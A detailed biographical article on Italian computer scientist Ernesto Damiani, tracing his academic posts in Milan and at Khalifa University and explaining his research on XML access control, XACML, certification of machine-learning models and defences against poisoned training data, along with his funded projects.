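# Ernesto Damiani: academic career, research and public roles

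## Education and academic posts in Pavia, Milan and Abu Dhabi

Ernesto Damiani is an Italian computer scientist who works on the security of software systems and data. He is a full professor at the University of Milan, where he leads the SESAR Lab, a research group on secure networked software. He is also dean of computing and mathematical sciences at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, according to the university's *Graduate Catalog* for 2025–2026.

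### Degrees and ranks in Italy

Damiani took his first degree in Pavia and his doctorate at the University of Milan. He joined Milan's staff in 1996 and rose through all three grades then in the Italian academic system. Damiani (2018), in *Curriculum vitae*, dates the steps as follows.

| Years | Step | What the Italian title means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1979–1987 | *Laurea* in computer engineering, Pavia | The long single degree that Italian universities awarded before the reform of 1999, roughly equal to a master's |
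| 1990–1994 | *Dottorato* in computer science, Milan | The research doctorate, equivalent to a PhD |
| 1996–2000 | *Ricercatore*, Milan | "Researcher", at that time the permanent entry grade, close to an assistant professor |
| 2000–2002 | *Professore associato*, Milan | Associate professor, the lower of the two professorial grades |
| From 2002 | *Professore ordinario*, Milan | Full professor, the top grade |
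| 2008–2015 | Director of the doctoral school in computer science, Milan | An office that a professor holds on top of the chair |

Damiani lists no post for the years between his laurea and his doctorate, or for the two years before Milan hired him as a *ricercatore*. He became a full professor (*ordinario*) six years later, in 2002. That is the highest academic grade, so later changes in his Milan career have been to the offices he holds rather than his rank.

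The largest of those offices was the directorship of the doctoral school, which Damiani describes as one of the biggest in Italy for computer science. His term ended in 2015, but he later took up a similar job. In November 2025, his University of Milan staff page, *Damiani Ernesto*, listed him as a full professor and coordinator of a research doctorate.

### The SESAR Lab

SESAR stands for Secure Service-oriented Architectures Research. A service-oriented architecture is software built from separate services that call one another over a network. An online shop built this way charges cards and books couriers by sending requests to payment and delivery services, which other companies may run. In *Advanced security service certificate for SOA*, Pazzaglia, Lotz, Damiani and colleagues (2011) call this "a major architectural style for large-scale infrastructures". This architecture also creates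 a security problem, because the shop's owner cannot look inside the services the shop depends on.

Damiani's 2018 curriculum vitae has a single entry, "2002 to the present", for both his full professorship and his directorship of the SESAR lab. The professorship dates from 2002, but the lab may have started later.

The lab's research has expanded well beyond the subject in its name. *SESAR Lab*, an undated description by the partner centre IRIXYS, lists its research interests as knowledge management, geo-localisation and mobile networks, and the security of distributed systems, and names Telecom Italia and the software company SAP as examples of its applied work. More recent entries in the lab's *News* focus more on artificial intelligence. In October 2021 the lab prepared a session on securing AI for the Expo in Dubai, and in March 2024 it offered students thesis topics on generative AI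 for household 3D printing. An undated list on the lab's website has 26 research projects, nine of them listed as open. In 2018 Damiani said his team in Italy had 15 researchers.

He also oversees a project called HH4AI at Human Hall, a University of Milan centre, according to the centre's *Ernesto Damiani*.

### Visiting posts and IRIXYS

Damiani also held short appointments elsewhere from early in his Milan career. By his own dates, he was a visiting professor at La Trobe University in Melbourne (1998–1999) and at George Mason University in Virginia (1999–2000), and he returned to George Mason in 2006 as a fellow of its Center for Secure Information Systems. He was an adjunct professor at the University of Technology, Sydney, in 2008 and at the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano in 2011–2012. He visited INSA Lyon, a French engineering school, and the Université de Bourgogne in 2010–2011,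 and Tokyo Denki University from 2011 to 2013.

Damiani's connection with Lyon continued through IRIXYS, an international research centre on "intelligent digital systems" that INSA Lyon, the University of Passau in Germany and the University of Milan run together. He became co-director in 2016, alongside Lionel Brunie and Harald Kosch, and still held the post in 2018, according to his curriculum vitae from that year. IRIXYS supports doctoral students in data security and data-intensive systems through MDPS, a joint doctoral college dating from 2008, and works to transfer research results to industry. INSA Lyon gave Damiani an honorary doctorate in 2017, which he lists under education next to the doctorate he earned in Milan.

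From 2006 to 2009 Damiani also chaired the board of MiPiace.com, a firm in Piacenza that later became British Telecom Enia. In November 2018 he listed a seat on the board of DFLabs, a company that handles security incidents, and two start-ups he had co-founded in 2017. Moon Cloud monitors cloud systems, and Inpolitix sells services to political campaigns.

### Arrival in Abu Dhabi: EBTIC and information security

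Damiani's first post in Abu Dhabi was another visiting one, in 2012–2013, at the Etisalat British Telecom Innovation Center (EBTIC), a research centre. In 2014 he took on two longer roles, as leader of EBTIC's Big Data Initiative and as full professor and director of the Information Security Research Center at Khalifa University. At EBTIC he worked on large-scale data analysis, while the Khalifa center was a university unit for information security, his older subject. Biographies often confuse the two roles.

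Other biographies give him different titles on his arrival. *Ernesto Damiani*, a 2022 conference biography from 5G Italy, describes him joining Khalifa as chair of its information security group and programme, and EBTIC as a research professor. The titles are compatible, since one person can chair a teaching programme and direct a research centre in the same field.

In 2014, Damiani joined the Khalifa University of Science, Technology and Research, a predecessor of his current employer, Khalifa University. According to Khalifa University's *Facts at a Glance* (2024), the present institution was formed in February 2017, when the Petroleum Institute and the Masdar Institute merged with the university he had joined.

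Neither early post has a clear end date. In November 2018 he still listed his directorship of the Information Security Research Center as current. The EBTIC role lasted longer. An older version of SESAR Lab's *Ernesto Damiani*, with publication figures from January 2021, lists him as leader of EBTIC's Big Data area. Khalifa University's online profile of him in May 2024 listed neither post.

### The Center for Cyber-Physical Systems

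In July 2018 Khalifa University set up the Center for Cyber-Physical Systems (C2PS), with Damiani as founding director. A cyber-physical system uses networked computers to sense and control physical equipment in a feedback loop. Sensors send readings, such as the position of a car or the load on a power line, over a network to a computer, which chooses a response for a motor, valve or switch to carry out. An intruder who falsifies the readings can cause physical damage, which makes security expertise useful in the field.

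On Khalifa University's *Center for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the centre's web page, Damiani sets out four areas of work:

- edge-cloud computation and blockchain (edge computing means processing data near the sensor, and a blockchain is a shared ledger that is hard to alter)
- mobile networks and 5G
- data analytics and applied AI
- cybersecurity and privacy

The intended uses are in energy, transport, logistics, healthcare and manufacturing. An internal university grant funds the centre, while companies and other funding agencies in the United Arab Emirates fund particular projects. The university also describes C2PS as the only centre in the country that can design electronic chips for communication, security, healthcare and other uses, but the page offers no comparison to support this publicity claim.

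The project record in Khalifa University's research database is a better measure of C2PS's size. It dates the project from 30 June 2018 to 30 June 2023 and lists Damiani as principal investigator, the researcher responsible for the project, with 18 colleagues as co-investigators. The three other projects on his database page have between two and five investigators each. So C2PS included a good part of the university's computing and engineering staff, which fits Damiani's remark that it draws on several departments. The record doesn't include the amount of funding.

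The record gives names without disciplines, but narrower projects involving some of the same people suggest the range of their fields. Werghi, one of the 18, led work on automated threat detection in X-ray images from 2019 to 2022. Gebrehiwot, also one of the 18, is principal investigator of a project on quantum metrology, the use of quantum effects to make very precise measurements. Damiani is a co-investigator on both. He was also a co-investigator on a 2019–2022 project to develop a self-driving electric vehicle that relies on sensing from the surrounding infrastructure, a clear example of a cyber-physical system.

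In late 2018, a few months after the centre opened, Damiani said he had 20 researchers in his team in the Emirates, more than he had in Italy. The project's term ended in June 2023, but the centre continued, and Khalifa University still described him as the centre's Senior Director in May 2024.

### One institute, several names

Khalifa University added the Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Systems Institute a year after C2PS. SESAR Lab relayed the announcement on 18 July 2019, describing the institute as the country's first for AI. The announcement also included a new programme of AI degrees and a second round of a robotics competition. By the summer of 2020, Damiani was senior director of the institute, director of C2PS, research professor at EBTIC, and professor of electrical and computer engineering (Solomon, 2020, *Khalifa University Faculty Named Country's Top Scientist*).

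By February 2021, SESAR Lab was describing him as the leader of an institute with a different name, Khalifa's Robotics and Intelligent Systems Institute. KUST Review's *Ernesto Damiani Board member*, a page of the university's magazine, also lists him as senior director of an institute with that name. Neither source mentions a renaming, but it is the most likely explanation, because the post of senior director and half of the name carry over from the earlier one, and neither the university nor its magazine credits him with both institutes.

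A third version appears in ABIEventi's *CINI Professore Ordinario*, a biography for an Italian banking-security conference, which lists him as senior director of an "Institute for Automation, Information Science and Communication". The biography is undated, but it credits him with more than 14,700 citations on Google Scholar. His curriculum vitae gives 13,678 for June 2018, and the older SESAR Lab biography gives 18,200 for January 2021. If the figure was current, the text was written between those dates, around the time the AI institute opened. The name could be a provisional one for the same body or that of a separate unit that soon disappeared.

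Khalifa's May 2024 profile of him does not mention the institute in any form. It also lists him as "Professor of Practice" in electrical and computer engineering, where he had previously been listed as professor. Universities usually reserve the new title for people whose standing rests partly on work outside academic research, but the profile contains no explanation of the change.

### From acting dean to dean

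Damiani is dean of the College of Computing and Mathematical Sciences, one of three colleges at Khalifa University. The post has a wider scope than any of the centres, covering computer engineering, computer science, mathematics, statistics, artificial intelligence, and autonomous systems and networks. The other two colleges cover engineering and the physical sciences, and medicine and the health sciences.

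Damiani was at first acting dean. He signed the college's welcome message, online in May 2024, as "Acting Dean", although it opens with "As Dean of the College". Khalifa University's *Graduate Catalog* for 2024–2025 also lists him as acting dean, but the 2025–2026 edition lists him as dean, so his permanent appointment came between the two editions. It is less certain when he became acting dean; the dated evidence shows only that he held the post by May 2024.

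The 2025–2026 catalogue is also the university's latest dated confirmation that he is dean. Two biographies that were online in August 2026 differ on his Khalifa posts. World Policy Conference's *Ernesto Damiani* lists him as dean and director of C2PS, while the newer version of SESAR Lab's *Ernesto Damiani* lists no Khalifa post. The omission is weak evidence that he has left, because the publication statistics were also cut when the page was shortened. Both biographies also call him president of CINI, the consortium through which Italian public universities pool computing research. CINI has elected Stefano Russo to that office, so neither biography is a reliable guide to the posts he held when it was read.

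Damiani's directorship of C2PS is less certain than his deanship. SIGAPP France's *Ernesto Damiani*, a speaker's biography from 2025, lists both positions, and the centre's page still had his signature as director in February 2026. But in April 2026 Khalifa University's computer science department page listed Hadi Otrok, one of the 18 co-investigators, as "Deputy Director | Director" of C2PS. The double title may reflect a promotion with the old title left in, or it may combine two separate jobs. Damiani's statement on the centre's page seems to date from the centre's early years, so its presence there in 2026 is weak evidence that he was still director. "Founding director" is correct either way, and "director" is well supported up to 2025.

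### Two professorships at once

Since 2014, Damiani has held a chair in Milan and a post in Abu Dhabi, and the two positions have led to joint work. Researchers from Khalifa and the SESAR Lab wrote a paper on process mining, the reconstruction of how a business works from its computer logs, and in October 2019 the lab reported that the paper had been nominated for a student prize. In 2021 Damiani presented PLACES, a system for tracking COVID-19 that Khalifa developed with the Milan lab. The two universities had made the link formal in November 2019, when Elio Franzini, then rector of Milan, and Arif Al Hammadi, executive vice president of Khalifa, signed an agreement in Milan to create a Joint Lab for Embodied Artificial Intelligence, based in Khalifa's new AI institute. Embodied AI is AI that acts through a physical body, usually a robot. Neither Khalifa's 2024 profile nor the SIGAPP France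 biography gives Damiani a title in the joint lab.

Biographies disagree about the terms on which he holds his Milan chair. 5G Italy described him in 2022 as "on extended leave" from the Milan department, and IDEX, the Abu Dhabi defence exhibition, used the same phrase. On that account, he kept the Milan post but not its duties, and his main job was in Abu Dhabi. Others describe him as working in both posts. Khalifa University wrote in 2024 that he "holds a full professorship" in Milan and leads the lab there, and SIGAPP France wrote in 2025 that he "serves also as Full professor". His own 2018 curriculum vitae lists both professorships as current and does not mention leave.

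The employer's record should carry more weight than any of these. The University of Milan's staff page for Damiani lists teaching in every academic year from 2019/20 to 2025/26, as well as doctoral coordination and office hours by appointment. This is hard to reconcile with a full leave of absence in 2022, when 5G Italy described him as on leave. The 5G Italy text also says he was leading the lab and heading the doctoral programme while on leave, which would be unusual.

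The phrase "on extended leave" probably comes from a biography written in the years after 2014 that organisers kept copying. The 5G Italy biography opens with how he joined Khalifa and gives the titles he held when he arrived, and its sentence about leave is almost identical to the one IDEX used. He may well have been on leave at that time. Milan's list of his teaching starts only in 2019/20, so it doesn't rule out earlier leave, but no source gives a start or end date for any. The list shows that Milan assigned him courses, but it doesn't show how much he taught in person or how he divides the year between the two cities. For the period from 2019 to late 2025, "full professor at Milan" is the accurate description, and a current biography should not say he is on extended leave without new evidence from the university.

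## Research from XML access control to certified machine learning

In his 2018 curriculum vitae, Damiani named three areas where his research had had the most effect: the security of service-oriented and cloud systems, computation on encrypted data, and data formats such as XML. Since then he has also published on the security of machine learning. He did the work described here with others, writing the XML papers with three colleagues and most of the certification and machine-learning papers with Claudio Ardagna and Marco Anisetti in Milan.

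### Access control for XML documents

XML is a text format that puts each piece of information between named tags, and one tagged element can contain others. A hospital could store a patient's record as one XML document, with a "diagnosis" element inside a "medical" element. Around 2000, common web servers could restrict access to directories or, with some effort, to whole files, but not to parts of a file. A billing clerk who needed a patient's address would also get the diagnosis, unless the hospital split the record into separate files.

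Damiani, Sabrina De Capitani di Vimercati, Stefano Paraboschi and Pierangela Samarati designed a system that protects individual elements of an XML document. They published an early version in *Design and implementation of an access control processor for XML documents* (2000) and explained its rules for a wider readership in *Controlling Access to XML Documents* (2001). Each rule allows or forbids a person or group to read part of a document, and can be limited to readers connecting from a particular network.

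Suppose a hospital writes three rules:

1. Hospital staff may read the record and everything in it.
2. Billing clerks may not read "medical" or anything in it.
3. Billing clerks may read the "treatment code" inside "medical".

| Part of the record | Physician sees | Billing clerk sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient: name and address | Yes | Yes |
| Medical: diagnosis | Yes | No |
| Medical: treatment code | Yes | Yes |
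| Billing: insurer and amount | Yes | Yes |

When a clerk asks for the record, the server works down from the top and marks each element "permit" or "deny". An element takes its parent's mark unless a more specific rule applies to it, so rule 2 overrides rule 1 for the diagnosis, and rule 3 overrides rule 2 for the treatment code. If two rules conflict and neither is more specific, the server denies access. It also hides any element that no rule covers. It then removes the hidden parts and sends the rest. The "medical" tags stay in the clerk's copy because they still enclose the treatment code.

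The gap could itself reveal that something was hidden, since a clerk who knows that every record must contain a diagnosis would notice a missing one. The four authors therefore let the server send a looser description of the format, in which required elements become optional, so that the clerk can't tell a hidden diagnosis from one that nobody entered. They preferred removal to encryption partly because some encryption schemes leave private data, in scrambled form, with people who have no right to it.

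An organisation can also mark a general rule as "hard", so that exceptions in individual documents don't override it. Damiani and colleagues acknowledged that, with so many options, whoever writes the rules has to think through how the rules interact. They built a graphical tool for trying out rules before using them.

### Damiani's part in XACML

XACML is a standard language for writing access policies, so that products from different companies can apply the same ones. OASIS, a consortium that develops open standards, ratified it in February 2003. Damiani's curriculum vitae describes him as "il proponente" (the proponent) of the language. OASIS's records support a weaker version of that claim.

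In February 2001, Simon Blackwell of the company Psoom formally asked OASIS for a mailing list to discuss a new committee and named Damiani as discussion leader (Blackwell, 2001, *Pre-TC Creation Discussion List Creation Request*). He said Damiani had already discussed the subject at length with other security specialists, and left him to decide how to proceed. Damiani replied that this was his first direct involvement in any OASIS activity and suggested approaching the existing security committee first. Karl Best announced the list for OASIS in *new OASIS discussion list* and named five people who had requested it, including Damiani and Samarati.

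Damiani was one of the committee's eleven proposers, according to Best (2001), in *OASIS TC call for participation*. Blackwell became chair. OASIS (2001) announced that the committee would build on existing work, including XACL, from IBM in Japan, and XML-AC, from Damiani's department in Milan. The Milan group also wrote in 2001 that the standard was based on its own research and that of Michiharu Kudo and Satoshi Hada.

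By the time the committee had a specification, Damiani was one of many contributors. *OASIS eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)*, edited by Godik and Moses (2002), lists 22 contributors, including Damiani and Samarati. When OASIS (2003) announced the ratification, it credited six companies by name and "other members" of the committee. It is therefore accurate to call Damiani "a proponent of XACML, whose research was one of its foundations", but calling him "the proponent" would leave out Blackwell, the IBM researchers and the other proposers.

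The finished language also works differently from the Milan system. A program sends a query about whether a particular person may perform a particular action, and XACML software returns "Permit", "Deny", "Indeterminate" or "NotApplicable" rather than pruning the document. Policy writers choose how to settle conflicts, for example by letting any denial take precedence. Godik and Moses still used a medical record as an example, with a rule that bars administrators from reading or writing its medical elements.

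XACML is still being developed. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (Legg and Dangerville, 2026), a committee draft published in February 2026, makes XACML the XML form of a more general policy model called ACAL. The draft moves XPath, the notation that the Milan group used to point to parts of a document, into a separate specification.

### Certifying services that change

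*Fine Grained Access Control for SOAP E-Services* (2001), by the same four authors, applied their approach to requests between programs. Such access rules protect a service from its callers, whereas certification addresses whether callers can trust the service. Damiani's curriculum vitae lists a 2008 book on security certification for open-source software, written with Ardagna and N. El Ioini, and his work with Ardagna and Anisetti extended certification to services and the cloud.

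In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) describe the usual certification scheme as three items, ⟨*p*, *ToC*, *E*⟩. *p* is a non-functional property, meaning how well a system behaves rather than what task it performs. *ToC*, the target of certification, is the system under examination. *E* specifies how to collect the evidence, for example through a set of tests. A certification authority defines all three, and an accredited laboratory collects the evidence. If the evidence supports the property, the authority can certify that the target has it.

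For an online shop's payment service, the property might be the confidentiality of card numbers, the target might be version 4.1 of the service, and the evidence might be a set of tests that try to read card numbers from its network traffic and logs. If the provider then releases version 4.2, the laboratory's results for version 4.1 don't show that the new version keeps card numbers secret, so someone has to collect new evidence.

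This can happen every time an application built from many services runs, because it may call on different services each time. Certification by testing dates to the 1980s, and Anisetti and colleagues write that this constant change put it in crisis. Research projects including ASSERT4SOA, in which Damiani was a principal investigator, responded with "dynamic" certification. Such a scheme works out the application's properties from those of its component services, and verifies them again as services change. If the shop switches to a new courier service, the scheme has to check whether the shop still has its certified properties. Re-verification keeps a certificate up to date but can't reveal a weakness that none of the tests or monitoring rules covers.

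### Why learned models are harder to certify

Damiani and Ardagna extended certification to machine learning in a conference paper, *Certified Machine-Learning Models*. *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (2023), which they wrote with Anisetti and Nicola Bena, a researcher at the SESAR Lab, cites that paper and describes the problem more fully.

A developer writes the rules of an ordinary program, and a tester can check each one against a specification. A malware detector trained on examples instead learns a boundary between harmful and harmless software, and nobody has specified where that boundary should be. It may classify a thousand test files correctly and still fail on one that an attacker has altered slightly.

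Anisetti and colleagues describe the difficulty as "non-deterministic" behaviour, a slightly loose term, since many trained models always give the same answer to the same input. Their more specific objections are stronger. Existing schemes assume that the target behaves clearly and unambiguously. These schemes also examine the finished system but ignore the data it learned from, which they compare to ignoring a human developer's experience and skills. And properties such as fairness, robustness and explainability have no generally accepted, rigorous definitions. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a proposal for certification by the Austrian inspection body TÜV Austria, also concludes that procedures for classical software don't transfer directly. Because that proposal came earlier, it is hard to accept Anisetti and colleagues' claim that their scheme is the first for machine learning.

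Damiani and his co-authors propose to certify the training data, the training process and the resulting model separately, each with its own property, target and evidence. They tried this on a malware detector, testing whether it would withstand an attacker who disguises malware while the detector is running.

| What they examined | Requirement | Finding | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | No maliciously altered examples | None found | Pass |
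| Training process | Two techniques that strengthen a model against attack | Neither used | Fail |
| Model in operation | Recall above 0.95 on disguised malware | Recall of 0 | Fail |

Recall is the share of relevant cases that a model catches, so this detector missed every disguised sample. A conventional test of the finished model would have found that too. The paper argues that the separate checks also help explain the failure, because training had included neither protective technique. This is plausible, but the detector wasn't retrained with those techniques to see whether it would then pass.

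Because there are no agreed definitions, each certified property includes the method used to verify it, so "robust" means robust against a stated attack at a stated threshold. This makes the claim checkable. One objection is that two certificates for "robustness" may refer to quite different tests, and neither covers an attack that the testers left out. Fairness and explainability are harder still, because people disagree about what to measure.

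It is also unclear how long a certificate should last. Developers retrain models as requirements change, and incoming data can drift from the training data even if the model doesn't change. A malware detector certified in January may face new kinds of malware by June. Anisetti and colleagues want certification to follow these changes and to guide retraining so that the model keeps its certified properties, but in their malware example they assess the model only once. They also leave open how to certify applications that combine several learned components.

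### A defence against poisoned training data

In the malware example, the data passed because a detection method found no poisoned examples. Such a method can miss some, and a defender usually has no clean copy of the data for comparison. *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a defence meant to limit the damage if the data is poisoned. The other authors are Damiani, Ardagna and Chan Yeob Yeun of Khalifa University. Bena wrote the software and the first draft, while Damiani contributed to the concept, methodology and supervision.

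They study an attack called label flipping. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam", and an attacker who changes some of the "spam" labels to "not spam" trains it to let spam through. In their experiments, the attacker can see and alter the training data but doesn't know which model the defender will use.

A common defence is to replace one model with an ensemble, a group of smaller models that each learn from a different part of the data and vote. Suppose five models vote on a spam email, and an attacker has flipped 100 training labels. If all 100 go to one model, that model may vote wrongly, but the other four outvote it. If each model gets 20, the damage may be too small to change any vote, or it may mislead three of the five, so that the ensemble lets the email through.

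Earlier ensembles relied on spreading the damage. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, assigned each data point to a model using a hash, a calculation that distributes the points evenly regardless of how suspicious they look. The 2025 method first assesses each data point with three indicators:

- how close it lies to the estimated boundary between the two classes
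- how far it is from its nearest neighbours with the same label, and from those with the opposite label
- how far it is from the centre of its own class, and from the centre of the other

Each indicator marks the point as risky or not. "Count" adds up the risky marks, giving a score from 0 to 3, while "Max" treats a point as risky if any indicator marks it as risky. "Round-robin" then spreads the points at each risk level evenly across the models, whereas "Sink" sends all the points with the highest score to a single model. The method never deletes suspicious points, because some of them will be genuine.

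Bena and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets, after balancing the two classes in each. Musk2, with 2,034 data points, is used to recognise musk molecules, and Spambase, with 3,626, to recognise spam. They flipped between 2% and 11% of the labels, choosing either points near the class boundary or points close to the opposite class, and used ensembles of 3 to 33 models. They ran 5,368 experiments, five times each.

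A single undefended model had a recall of 0.941 on clean Musk2 data and 0.918 on clean Spambase data. The two attacks lowered its recall, on average across both attacks and datasets, to 0.883 with 2% poisoning and 0.700 with 11%.

The authors then gave the defender perfect knowledge of which points were poisoned, to find out how well their routing could work at best. These are the average recalls under attack:

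| Model | Spambase | Musk2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model, no defence | 0.804 | 0.793 |
| Single model, poisoned points removed | 0.874 | 0.841 |
| Ensemble, Sink, perfect knowledge | 0.845 | 0.722 |
| Ensemble, Round-robin, perfect knowledge | 0.816 | 0.722 |

On Musk2, even perfect routing was worse than no defence. The dataset is small, and the poisoned points fall in a few clusters, so moving them leaves most of the models with almost no examples from those regions. (The paper also gives the Spambase Round-robin figure as 0.713 in one place, without explanation.)

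The later experiments use only Spambase, so the comparison with the older hash method covers only one dataset. In these experiments the defender no longer knows which points are poisoned and must rely on the indicators.

| Method | Average change in recall compared with no defence | Share of the gain from Sink with perfect knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count with Sink | +0.020 | 48% |
| Hash | +0.014 | 33% |
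| Count with Round-robin | +0.013 | 31% |
| Max with Round-robin | +0.011 | 26% |
| Max with Sink | −0.468 | |

The best version beats the hash method by 0.006, or about three more correct answers on the 457 test emails in the class under attack. The benefit grows as more labels are flipped. When at least 6% were flipped, Count with Sink gained 0.047 over no defence, but at 5% or less, the risk-based methods were on average slightly worse than no defence. Max with Sink probably fails because it sends every point with even one warning to the same model, leaving too little data for the others.

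The indicators also had an advantage they might not have in practice. One attack picks its targets by distance from a boundary and the other by distance from the centre of a class, and two of the indicators measure these same kinds of distance. Bena and colleagues also set the thresholds for "risky" separately for each attack, after experimenting. A real defender wouldn't know which attack to prepare for, and a real attacker who knew about the indicators could choose points that avoid them. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs tuning to each situation and depends heavily on the dataset, and they leave both problems to future work. They tested only simple models on tabular data, so the results don't show whether the method would protect large neural networks.

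The extra computation is modest. In timing tests, the full risk-based process took about 6 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds to train a single model, and the number of models had almost no effect on the time. Some rival ensembles have a mathematical proof that a prediction will not change unless the attacker poisons more than a certain number of points, but they can need over 1,000 models. The 2025 method has no such proof, but it did best with 9 models against one attack and 15 against the other.

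## Funded projects, the CINI presidency and AI policy work

The European Union paid for much of Damiani's research on certification, through projects that universities and companies carried out together. In his 2018 curriculum vitae, Damiani listed nine European projects and his role in each. The titles are easy to misread:

- The coordinator is the organisation that manages the whole project and answers to the European Commission for it.
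- A research unit leader runs one partner's share of the work.
- A principal investigator may be in charge of the whole project or only of one partner's share.

| Project | Role Damiani lists | Coordinator | Grant he lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecureSCM | Unit leader | – | €367,685 |
| ASSERT4SOA | Principal investigator | SAP, Germany | €459,884 |
| ARISTOTELE | Unit leader | – | €409,100 |
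| CUMULUS | Unit leader | – | €353,300 |
| PRACTICE | Unit leader | – | €308,600 |
| TOREADOR | Principal investigator | CINI, Italy | €1,160,250 |
| EVOTION | Unit leader | Oticon, Denmark | €295,125 |
| THREAT-ARREST | Scientific lead and unit leader | FORTH, Greece | €368,125 |
| CONCORDIA | Unit leader | Bundeswehr University Munich, Germany | €343,750 |

The grants total about €4.07 million. TOREADOR's €1.16 million went to CINI, the consortium of Italian universities, and the other €2.91 million went to the University of Milan. These are partners' shares of much larger projects. EVOTION, which used data on hearing loss to inform public health policy, received €4.96 million from the EU in total, according to CORDIS's *EVidenced based management of hearing impairments*. Milan's share was about 6%.

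CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, lists each project's coordinating organisation. Of the five projects in the table with a named coordinator, Damiani represented the coordinator only in TOREADOR. CORDIS places ASSERT4SOA's coordinator in Walldorf, Germany, and Milan's project register identifies it as SAP, so "principal investigator" there means head of Milan's share. "Scientific lead" has the same meaning in THREAT-ARREST, which FORTH, a Greek research foundation, coordinated. The University of Milan gives that title to whoever is responsible for a project within the university, whichever partner coordinates it.

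Damiani's curriculum vitae is the only source for his role and grant in SecureSCM, ARISTOTELE, CUMULUS and PRACTICE, though he claims only to have led a unit. The grant figure he gives for CONCORDIA, a network of European cybersecurity centres with 61 participants besides its coordinator, matches the one on *Opendata, web and dolomites*, a website that republishes EU grant data. His figure for TOREADOR is €37,500 lower than the €1,197,750 in CORDIS's *TrustwOrthy model-awaRE Analytics Data platfORm*. With the CORDIS figure, the nine grants total €4.10 million.

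### TOREADOR

TOREADOR ran from January 2016 to December 2018 and had a total budget of €6.3 million, according to the University of Salento. It aimed to let companies analyse large datasets without employing their own specialists. Damiani led the consortium from early 2016. In CORDIS's *Big data analytics for dummies*, he said small firms were slow to adopt such analysis because they lacked the expertise to turn a business goal into a technical plan, and because carrying out such a plan took a lot of time and money.

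The TOREADOR toolkit automated both steps. An online retailer that wanted to tailor its offers might use it as follows:

1. The retailer states its goals in a form that software can read, such as "group customers by behaviour" and "keep personal data private". The toolkit advises on whether this is feasible.
2. The toolkit converts the goals into a series of computations, without tying them to any company's products.
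3. A compiler turns that series into a program for a particular system, such as Amazon's cloud or the retailer's own servers.

Because the second step doesn't depend on the third, the retailer could change cloud provider without designing the analysis again.

The consortium tried the toolkit on aircraft engine maintenance, solar power plants, the activity logs of business software, and customers' clicks on shopping sites. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's final report, describes a complete workflow for each. The solar and shopping pilots ran on TOREADOR's platform. The other two ran on the partners' premises for privacy reasons, an option the toolkit allowed for firms with suitable computers. The consortium also applied its methods to pollution monitoring by Lombardy's regional IT agency.

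The industrial partners judged the results positive and useful, but they had helped design the pilots, and several were technology companies. Their judgment is reasonable evidence that the toolkit worked, but weaker evidence that a small manufacturer without specialists could use it.

### THREAT-ARREST and AERAS

THREAT-ARREST, which ran from September 2018 to August 2021, built a cyber range, a virtual environment in which staff practise defending computer systems without endangering real ones. The platform builds its exercises from a model of the organisation's system, which specifies the possible attacks, the defences against them, and the tools for checking whether those defences work. A shipping company and a hospital can therefore train on different threats.

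An exercise can combine working copies of software, simulated equipment, games and invented data. For instance, a hospital technician might have to trace an intruder through a copy of the hospital's network, with fictitious patients in its database. According to CORDIS's *THREAT-ARREST Cyber Security Threats and Threat Actors Training*, the platform then assesses the trainee and adapts later exercises.

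In July 2021, six weeks before the project ended, SESAR Lab's *THREAT-ARREST* (2021) reported that evaluation was under way with LightSource Labs in energy, Danaos in shipping and ARESS in healthcare. Hatzivasilis, Ioannidis and colleagues, including Damiani, later described the finished platform and its evaluation in the same three fields. A harder test would be whether people trained on the platform coped better with real attacks than others did.

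Damiani had a larger role in a related project, AERAS, which developed a cyber range for hospitals and public health systems between December 2019 and May 2025. The University of Milan's *A Cyber Range Training Platform for Medical Organisations and Systems Security (AERAS)* lists Milan as lead partner and Damiani as scientific lead. This makes AERAS a second European project, after TOREADOR, that his own institution coordinated. Its funding came from a scheme for staff exchanges between institutions.

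### National projects and later work

Damiani also lists two Italian projects, Security Horizons (€118,612) and KITE (€696,486). He led a research unit and a work package (a defined part of the project plan) in each. The KITE sum is larger than any of Milan's European grants, but he doesn't say who received it or whether it covers the whole project. Both projects had closed by the time *Security Threat Landscape* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2020) appeared.

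The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded "Pay with a Group Selfie", a system for making payments with a group photograph. Khalifa University's Center for Cyber-Physical Systems and the SESAR Lab were the main partners. According to SESAR Lab, they tested the system in open-air markets and showed a video of the trials at the centre's annual workshop in November 2019. Damiani lists the project in his curriculum vitae but does not state his role or the amount of funding.

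His later projects deal more with AI:

- CISC (2021–2025) set out to train 14 researchers in how people and AI can work together where mistakes are dangerous, such as in critical infrastructure. Damiani was scientific lead for Milan, according to the University of Milan's *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety Critical systems (CISC)*.
- PALM (2020–2023) studied data poisoning and other attacks on machine learning, with money from the Technology Innovation Institute in the UAE. The SESAR Lab planned to present it at the Dubai Expo, but Damiani's formal role is undocumented.
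- MUSA is a programme on urban sustainability. The University of Milan's *MUSA* names Damiani as one of nine scientific managers at the university.
- HH4AI is the project he oversees at Milan's Human Hall. Human Hall's profile of him gives no aims, dates or budget for it.

CONCORDIA also continued until March 2023. The University of Milan's *Cyber security cOmpeteNce fOr Research anD Innovation (CONCORDIA)* lists 22 publications for the project, including Damiani and Ardagna's *Certified Machine-Learning Models*.

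### What CINI does and what its president decides

CINI, which coordinated TOREADOR, is a non-profit consortium founded in December 1989 under the supervision of Italy's university ministry. It organises joint research, supports doctoral training, and signs contracts with companies and public bodies. Much of its work takes place in national laboratories, which are networks of research groups at different universities. In 2025 it had 54 member universities and 11 such laboratories, including ones for cybersecurity and AI, according to the University of Naples Federico II's *Professor Stefano Russo is the new president of the National Interuniversity Consortium*.

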